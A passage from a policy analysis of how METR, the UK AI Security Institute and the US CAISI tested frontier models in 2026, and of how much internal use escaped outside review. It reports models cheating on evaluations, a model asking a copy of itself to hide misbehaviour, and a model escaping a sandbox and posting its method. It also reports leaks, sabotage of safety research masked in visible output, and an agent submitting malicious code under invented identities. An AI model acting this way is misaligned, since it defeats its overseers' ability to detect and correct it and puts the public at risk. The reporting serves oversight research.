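For OpenAI, the best available check on the forecast is METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, seven months after Codex-Max. By METR's standard method, Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Doubling every four months from 2.7 hours would give about nine hours, so the forecast seems to have been fairly accurate, although METR did not trust the 11.3-hour figure.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

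METR had good access to Sol. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

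When METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, it estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, but this left METR with no data for several long tasks, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 11,400 hours.

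The same choice moved the estimate for Codex-Max by only about an hour. There are few very long tasks, so a handful of disputed results can change the estimate enormously when a model gets far enough to attempt them. A model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to complete it honestly. More time with Sol would not have fully solved this, since METR might also have needed new tasks that were harder to cheat on.

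METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents it had found while monitoring internal use. In some, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Staff or internal systems were therefore very likely using Sol before June 26, when OpenAI began releasing it to a small group of partners (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). METR does not say in its summary when that internal use began.

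METR found these incidents somewhat reassuring. Sol misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI noticed, so OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection and outsiders may be unable to tell it from a well-behaved one. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine which is the case, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

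Shortly before, METR had published its Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of internal models at four companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called periodic assessments of whole companies "much more promising" for judging the risks of misalignment than assessments of single models at release.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's publications on both Codex-Max and Sol. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR warns readers not to treat the Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight.

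Such a veto matters most for internal use, because nearly everything an outsider can learn about internal use is nonpublic. OpenAI could have blocked a warning that relied on the internal incidents, although it could not have stopped METR from running its tasks on the public version of Sol after release and publishing the results.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the turn to company data

Earlier that June, METR had run into a different problem with Claude Mythos 5. It wanted a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, so it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some in AI research (METR, 2026). An upper bound requires tasks that are clearly too hard for the model. If a model does well on nearly every task, the tester learns that it is at least that capable, but not how much more capable it is.

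Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. But these failures weren't enough to set an upper bound, and METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to get one from testing alone.

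METR could have predicted this. In its Codex-Max report, it had estimated that a combined agent matching the best result of any model on each task would score about 10 hours, or 15 and a half hours without the faulty tasks, and it considered even that estimate biased upwards. Its worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, so it was already forecasting models that its tasks might be unable to measure.

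METR based its assessment of Mythos 5 partly on trends and "a small amount" of additional information from Anthropic. It judged that the model's advance was roughly in line with the trend, and that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

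METR got much more information about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire about the model's abilities and the factors affecting control over it. METR also interviewed a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI research and development. It based its preliminary assessment primarily on this material and on trends from earlier models (METR, 2026).

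METR's own tests had only a supporting role. METR had API access with visible reasoning for ten business days and used a small number of tasks. In one, called Sunlight, the model does open-ended research and writes a report. Another, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR also used a benchmark of conceptual argument.

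This was probably a sensible use of two weeks. Developing hard tasks takes a long time, and Anthropic can run far more benchmarks than METR can. An employee may also know how much a model speeds up work inside the company, which METR could not find out through an API. But METR's conclusion then depends heavily on evidence from the company it is assessing.

Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment that its internal research was accelerating in line with current trends. But much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic. If both relied on the same 212 scores, their agreement shows mainly that METR interpreted the scores as Anthropic did. METR also ran a few tests of its own, which provide some separate support.

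By then, being "on trend" had also become less reassuring. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, notes that Mythos 5.1's score on Anthropic's capability index was right on the "Mythos-era trend", meaning that the model was keeping up with the faster progress that began around Mythos Preview. A model can be on such a trend and still use up a safety margin much sooner than one released in 2025.

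### Forty-seven days with Mythos 5.2

Three weeks after its summary of Mythos 5.1, METR had evaluated the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) dates its observations to September 23, 47 days before they appeared on November 9, when Anthropic released the model and its system card.

METR believed that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is available to all users. METR relied mainly on Mythos 5.2's strong performance in the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

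Outside testing (T) began by September 23, and probably earlier, because METR needed time to test the model before writing about it. If METR's access lasted ten business days, as it did for Mythos 5.1, and ended on September 23, it began on September 10. That would be 60 days before release, which is early for a pre-release test.

Because METR started early, the summary available on release day described a September snapshot of the model that was almost seven weeks old. METR calls this snapshot "Model 3 Early" in its longer assessment inside Anthropic. If Anthropic trained the model further before November 9, the released version may have had abilities that METR did not see.

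The date of first internal use, I, is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that during "prerelease testing" the models helped its engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations. Moving the company's software to a new system or language is real work, so this was internal deployment even though Anthropic called it testing. But "prerelease" could mean any time before November 9, so it is unclear when staff began using the models.

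The interview weakly suggests that some employees had already worked with Mythos 5.2 by September 23, because METR used what the researcher told it as evidence that the model was a substantial improvement. However, the researcher may only have been describing test results. Staff had also used Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and it would be surprising if Anthropic had kept a much stronger model from them for most of the autumn.

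If Anthropic's staff were using the model by September 23, they had used it for at least 47 days before METR's pre-release findings became public. If they began later, that period was shorter than 47 days and METR tested the model before its first internal use, which would be unusual.

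## The UK AI Security Institute, from Claude Mythos Preview to the withheld models of September 2026

UK AISI is part of the British government, but it has no more legal right to see an unreleased model than METR or Apollo does. Developers share models with it voluntarily. It lists £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the institute has no regulatory power and shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

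### What the voluntary agreements cover

The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on July 8, 2026, that the institute already had pre-deployment access to recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Microsoft had also signed an agreement in May that covered tests of high-risk abilities and safeguards. The word "core" allows for exceptions, and "pre-deployment" could mean any time before public release. The few known testing periods were short, with less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three working days for the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6.

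Anthropic has given the most detail about what it shares. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) recounts that the company said in September 2025 it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with nonpublic configurations, early safeguards and internal security information. The New York Times reported in 2026 that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. Both accounts could be right, since a tester can learn a lot about a model's safeguards without learning how the company trained it.

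The institute receives checkpoints as well as release candidates, at least from Anthropic. In November 2025, UK AISI reported testing a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. It later tested early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. Less is public about which versions OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide.

UK AISI has also attacked the internal monitors of frontier AI companies to find weaknesses, and published early lessons in July 2026. This work may reveal more about the safety of internal use than another test of a model would, because a company relies on its monitors to notice when a model misbehaves.

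### Six weeks of internal use

Anthropic published the date of first internal use, I, for Claude Mythos Preview. It made an early version available to staff on February 24, 2026. It announced the model and published a system card on April 7, so the public's delay, P − I, was 42 days. That day it also gave a limited number of partner organisations access, only for defensive cybersecurity. It decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

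Before giving staff the model, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review to get some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. This was the first time it had held such a review before widespread internal use. The model passed, but early versions then did several things that alarmed the company.

In one test, a simulated user told an early version to try to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model gained broad internet access and sent the message. It then posted details of its method, unasked, on several obscure public websites. During ordinary work, early versions also published internal technical material against a user's wishes. When a researcher asked to end one evaluation job, they shut down other people's jobs too. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, these versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

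Anthropic admitted that "we were not aware of the level of risk" when it first gave early versions of the model to staff. Most of this behaviour occurred in long sessions on networked computers, and Anthropic's automated audit had trouble imitating those sessions. All the severe incidents involved early versions, some of which Anthropic had also shared with outside pilot users. It saw nothing as serious from the final version.

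These incidents suggest that testing before internal use would not be enough. An outside tester with access to the model on February 23 might well have missed this behaviour, because Anthropic found much of it only when people used the model for real work. Testing first is still worthwhile, but a company also has to monitor what the model does afterwards. Monitoring was especially important for Mythos Preview because Anthropic used it more autonomously than any earlier model.

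The date outside testing began is not public. Anthropic's system card contained results from outside testers, so they must have had access before April 7. UK AISI needs a few days to two weeks for automated tests alone, so it probably had the model by late March, and possibly much earlier. It is therefore unclear how long Anthropic staff had been using Mythos Preview when the institute first got access, or whether the two groups ever had the same checkpoint.

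### The cyberattack tests

Anthropic did not name the outside testers who assessed the model's hacking abilities, but its summary closely matches what UK AISI published on April 13, six days after the announcement. The New York Times reported that the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and security experts widely cited its findings.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

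Such challenges test one skill at a time, so the institute also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

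Mythos Preview did not finish the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. This is weak evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office computing sections.

The ranges were also easier than many real targets, because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

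After publishing these results, the institute received a newer checkpoint. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives the new scores:

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |

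The difference between 3 and 6 successes is only weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished a range that no model had finished before, and other benchmarks show a similar improvement.

The research group Epoch AI collected those benchmarks. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal checkpoint, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, from the much stronger "April" version that Anthropic gave its partners on April 7. Epoch AI estimates that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead, which puts the April version roughly four months of ordinary progress ahead of the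 early checkpoint.

Epoch AI treats UK AISI's newer checkpoint as the April version. If that is right, the institute's much-cited post of April 13 described a weaker model than the one partners already had, and the institute received the partners' version at least six days after they did. The institute accurately called its first round of work pre-deployment testing, but it would have tested the partners' version only after its release to them. The post called the model only "Mythos Preview", and readers had to consult Anthropic's system card to learn that outside testers had assessed an early snapshot.

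### A simulated job inside an AI company

The institute's other test of Mythos Preview directly concerned internal use. UK AISI gave the model the role of a research agent inside an AI company, as it had with Claude Opus 4.6, and watched for sabotage of safety research. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports on 297 scenarios, some involving research that threatened the model's continued operation. Anthropic provided the full chain of thought and two unreleased checkpoints.

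Mythos Preview never started sabotage on its own, and it almost never refused to help with safety research, whereas some earlier Claude models had often refused. In a harder test, the institute used another model to write realistic records of an agent beginning to sabotage a project. It cut each record off partway and gave it to Mythos Preview as its own work so far. Mythos Preview could then correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

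The earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning and its visible output disagreed 65% of the time, compared with 5% and 8% for the two older models. Typically, it reasoned about sabotage while presenting the work as harmless. The institute did not know why Mythos Preview was so different, and it could not have measured the difference without the chain of thought.

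These percentages are not estimates of how often the model would sabotage research at Anthropic, because in ordinary use it would first have to begin the sabotage itself or take over a project that another model had begun to sabotage. The clean result in the first test is also doubtful, since Mythos Preview may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. When it was asked to tell test records from records of real use, it was right 78% of the time.

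The public still learned a good deal. Anthropic summarised the findings on April 7 without naming the institute, and said it considered the weakness fairly narrow. UK AISI published its own account on April 27, 62 days after staff began using the model, and did not mention any review of the text by Anthropic. By then the institute had also tested a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, which never continued the sabotage.

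### Test budgets and short windows

A test result also depends on how much computing power the tester lets the model use. AI models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a cyber range. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap, so it would probably have done better with more tokens.

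The institute uses a much lower cap of 2.5 million tokens when it measures progress over time, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with this cap, and all six on every attempt without it. The institute keeps the low cap partly because recent models succeed so often without one that it can no longer calculate a time horizon.

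According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), UK AISI warned more broadly in July 2026 that people should interpret a model's measured cyber risk in light of the test's computing budget, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Low-budget tests could lead developers and governments to underestimate a model's cyber risk and make bad decisions about releasing it.

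The institute also found that newer models gain more than older ones when the cap is raised, so a low cap probably hides more of the newer models' ability and makes progress look slower than it is.

Testing with large token budgets takes time as well as money. Suppose an agent reads and writes a combined 500 tokens a second. An attempt with 2.5 million tokens would take 83 minutes, and one with 100 million would take 2.3 days. Ten of the longer attempts would also take 2.3 days if the developer let the tester run them all at once, but 11.6 days if it allowed only two at a time.

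A tester with three working days would then have to reduce either the budget or the number of attempts. With fewer attempts, the tester is more likely to miss an ability. If a model takes over the network in 30% of attempts, as the early Mythos Preview did, the chance of seeing no takeover is about 3% with ten attempts but 34% with three.

A success under these conditions is still informative, because a model that can take over a network on a small budget can presumably do so on a larger one. A failure is much less informative, because employees may use the same model for weeks with as many tokens as the company will pay for, and could discover abilities that a short outside test missed.

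### The models withheld in September 2026

The institute's access was never fully secure, and by the summer of 2026 the US government was restricting who could use American models. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. When the government lifted the ban weeks later, Mythos 5 returned only for approved US-based organisations.

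UK AISI was still able to test Mythos 5 in July. In 10 of 122 runs with Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, agents took 19 actions that the institute had not authorised. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and the institute found no real-world harm.

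The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. Anthropic later paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. The incident shows that a tester with deep access can put the public at risk, which is a better reason for caution than the possibility of leaks, the reason developers usually give.

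Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting the institute test it first. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that this had caused concern in the British government and at the institute, Ticong reports. The Cabinet Office replied only that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners.

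Politico gave a fuller explanation on September 24, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

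Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, names these three as the models affected. The evidence that they were affected is weaker than the evidence for Mythos 5.1, whose absence the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. The institute may have seen earlier checkpoints of the three before the request.

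A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". This seems to conflict with Narayan's statement in July that the institute was receiving the leading companies' models before deployment. The two statements could both be true if US agencies had finished first on earlier occasions. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

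Even a polite request to wait can eliminate a short testing window. If a company offers a model to governments 30 days before release and the US review takes 25, the British institute has five days left to test it. A voluntary federal framework announced earlier in the year would allow the US review to take all 30 days, leaving the institute no time before release.

METR, an American organization, still tested both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 before their release. The institute could also have tested Claude Fable 5.1, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.1, once it was on sale. But Fable's stronger safeguards would have made it a poor guide to what the model could do without them, or to what Anthropic's staff could do with the model.

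On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that developers could again give the institute early access without conflict with the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying for the reversal and lists Google DeepMind among the companies involved. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters.

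The reversal allowed the companies to share models but did not require them to. UK AISI published four posts between October 12 and October 26, and none of their titles names Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol. The institute does much of its work privately and may have tested them that way. By late October the obstacle had apparently gone, but the public could not tell whether the institute had received any of the withheld models.

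### The debate over a legal duty to test

Narayan had defended the voluntary system that summer, arguing that it worked because the leading companies were already sharing their main models before deployment. He also told Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. As of August, the government had not committed to compulsory testing.

The defence has some force. Anthropic has voluntarily given the institute early checkpoints, private reasoning text and details of its safeguards. A law might secure only the minimum it specifies, even from companies that now provide more. It would also have to define what needs testing, a difficulty eWeek raises. A model with internet access, login credentials and permission to run programs poses different risks from the same model answering questions in a chat window.

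But because the system is voluntary, companies can decline to give the institute access. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without doing so first, and in September 2026 a request from a foreign government was apparently enough to interrupt the arrangement. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, told The New York Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework".

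By October Narayan himself sounded less satisfied. According to Butcher, he planned to warn in a speech on October 12 that the leading AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. He was expected to announce a narrower measure, which would tighten the rules on when operators of critical national infrastructure must report AI-related security breaches but would not require anyone to test a model.

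A British duty to test probably would not have prevented the September episode. The obvious way to enforce such a duty is to ban the sale of untested models in Britain. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so Anthropic would not have broken the ban. With Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the companies would have had to choose between delaying the British release and defying the White House, and they would probably have delayed.

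A ban on sales would also do little about internal use. Anthropic's staff could have worked with Mythos Preview for those 42 days, or for a year, without the company selling anything in Britain. To limit internal use, Parliament would have to regulate what an American company does on its own computers, or persuade the US government to do so. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to seek common international safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, but President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

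## US government testing by CAISI and the unpublished federal framework

The White House wanted American agencies to test new models before Britain did, but the public knows much less about the American tests than about the British ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has published reports on only a few. In August 2026 the White House finished a separate framework for reviewing the most capable models before release, but it has refused to publish the framework.

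### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), depends on voluntary agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the two companies would let the institute test their major new models "prior to and following their public release". The agreements also covered joint research on how to assess and reduce safety risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as not legally binding.

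On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as enabling "government evaluation of AI models before they are publicly available", as well as tests after release. The emphasis had moved from safety research towards national security and competition with other countries. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the 2024 wording may no longer apply.

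Neither wording clearly obliges a company to share a model it never intends to release. "Prior to and following their public release" depends on there being a release, so without one it sets no date by which CAISI should have access. The 2026 wording is a little broader, because a model that only staff use is not "publicly available" and CAISI could therefore test it under the agreement. But "enable" only means permit, so the company could presumably decline.

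NIST did not say in either announcement how long before a model's release the government gets access, and it did not mention internal use. The agreements may contain stricter terms than NIST's summaries describe.

### More than 40 evaluations

NIST reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased".

NIST's count of "more than 40 such evaluations" probably includes tests of models that were already on sale or free to download, because NIST had just mentioned testing both before and after release. If CAISI did them all after its first agreements, it completed about two a month.

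The phrase "remain unreleased" could also cover a model that the company planned to release a few weeks later, one it had abandoned, or Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April but not to the general public. Only a test of a model that the company intended to keep for its own staff would show that CAISI's access extends to purely internal models, and NIST did not say whether there had been such a test.

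CAISI seems to have good access to the models it tests. NIST says developers "frequently" give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, which makes refusals less likely to hide what the models can do. However, outsiders cannot tell which of the 40 evaluations used such models.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which are facilities and computer networks the government has approved for secret information. There, a nuclear weapons specialist could ask a model questions that would themselves reveal secrets if sent to a company's ordinary servers. Experts from across the government can take part and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. A private tester such as METR would find this kind of work very hard to arrange.

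But the results may also be classified, in which case CAISI could not publish them. For the unreleased models in its total, the public does not know which versions CAISI tested, when it got them, whether the developers' staff were already using them, or what it found.

### What CAISI has published about American models

CAISI's 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

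The clearest examples of published tests date from late 2024, when the American and British institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in both cases after the model's release. In NIST's list of the center's publications, all the later entries about tests of particular models concern Chinese models, made by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

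In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. On June 26 Republican Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its research again "to the extent possible". In his letter, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers. He also praised CAISI for exposing security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

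Yet the center kept publishing assessments, first of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on June 16, and then in July, jointly with UK AISI, of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to make its weights downloadable by July 27.

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, apparently UK AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives an average of 17 steps for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes gave this last figure as an average for the group, so readers can infer little from it about any one model or how risky that model would be inside its developer's offices.

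The simplest explanation is that the halt applied only to American models, so CAISI could still report on Chinese ones. The British institute's involvement could explain why the Kimi K3 report came out, but not why CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2 and, later, GLM-5.3. Reports on the Chinese models disclose fewer secrets, because anyone can download the models. They also support the administration's case that American AI is ahead. But the administration has not publicly explained the rule.

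If this explanation is right, the halt had little immediate effect on what readers could learn, because CAISI had published almost nothing on individual American models for a year and a half. But the halt made it less likely that readers would ever learn about the unreleased ones.

### New managers in the White House

By the autumn the government had renamed the center again. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

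On November 8, 2026, the Associated Press reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to the story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. This was apparently Chris Fall, whom NIST quoted as director in May. The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

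The center still publishes, but it seems to have stopped reporting on the safety of American models. NIST's list includes the assessment of GLM-5.3, a model that Z.ai released in mid-August, and newer guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. The center is also inviting comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's performance. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the missing reports on American models to August, although Budd wrote his letter in June.

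Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had summarised a story in The Information that the administration planned a more formal change, moving three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

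Both men may have had influence over the center for some time. According to the same story, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited them to help manage it about six months earlier, which would be well before the reported halt in June. Budd addressed his letter to the same two men. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money, which it probably needs. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but the center publishes so little about American models that outsiders would find it very hard to notice if someone did.

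### What Executive Order 14409 says

The testing framework comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), but the framework that officials later wrote to carry it out is not public.

The order puts the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects the government's most sensitive networks, in charge of designing the framework. They must consult others, including the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. A May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of this group, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The order does not name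 CAISI, but Reuters reports that the center has a role in the framework.

A review begins when a developer voluntarily approaches the government about a model "under development". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether it is a "covered frontier model", based on a classified set of tests of advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold that is not public. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies.

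The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The 30-day period is a maximum, so a company that gave the government two days would still be within it. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and BGR reports that some industry officials wanted 14.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners. Many news reports describe the 30 days as coming before public release, which can be later. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, 2026, and launched it publicly on July 9. If those partners had counted as "trusted partners", a full 30-day review would have begun on May 27. Counting from the public launch, it would have begun on June 9, 17 days before the partners got the model.

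Even the earlier date may come after internal use begins. Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to staff on February 24, 2026, and released the model to partners on April 7. A review starting 30 days before the partner release would have begun on March 8, when staff had already had the model for 12 days. If a company uses a model internally for more than 30 days before giving it to partners, this review cannot cover the start of that use.

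A model that never leaves the company has no date from which to count back the 30 days. The first step could still apply, because a model can be "under development" whether or not the company plans to release it, so a developer could ask the NSA about a purely internal model. The order is more helpful here than the wording of the 2024 agreements, but it does not require developers to ask, and it sets no deadline for an answer.

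The threshold also depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below it despite being very good at deceiving its developer or speeding up AI research. A model that can do advanced AI research is probably also good at finding flaws in software, so the threshold may still cover it. But reviewers who look only for hacking ability could miss a tendency to sabotage, which Apollo and UK AISI test for separately.

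Another problem with the design is that the NSA helps set the standard and its director then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the government to catch errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points this out and proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already work with secret information and do not depend on money from AI developers. The paper acknowledges that this would take extra time, which could be a serious problem in a review of 30 days or less.

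### What journalists have learned about the framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had met its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. They planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

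Most public information about the contents comes from anonymous people briefed on that meeting, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The table separates these accounts from the text of the order.

| | Text of the executive order | What sources told journalists about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for advanced cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; no clear definition of either |
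| Start of a review | The developer approaches the government; the NSA director decides whether the model is covered | The developer submits a model voluntarily, preferably one close to public release |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review before release |
| Who runs it | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design it; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
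| Use by employees during the review | Not mentioned | Limited, with detailed logs of who has access |

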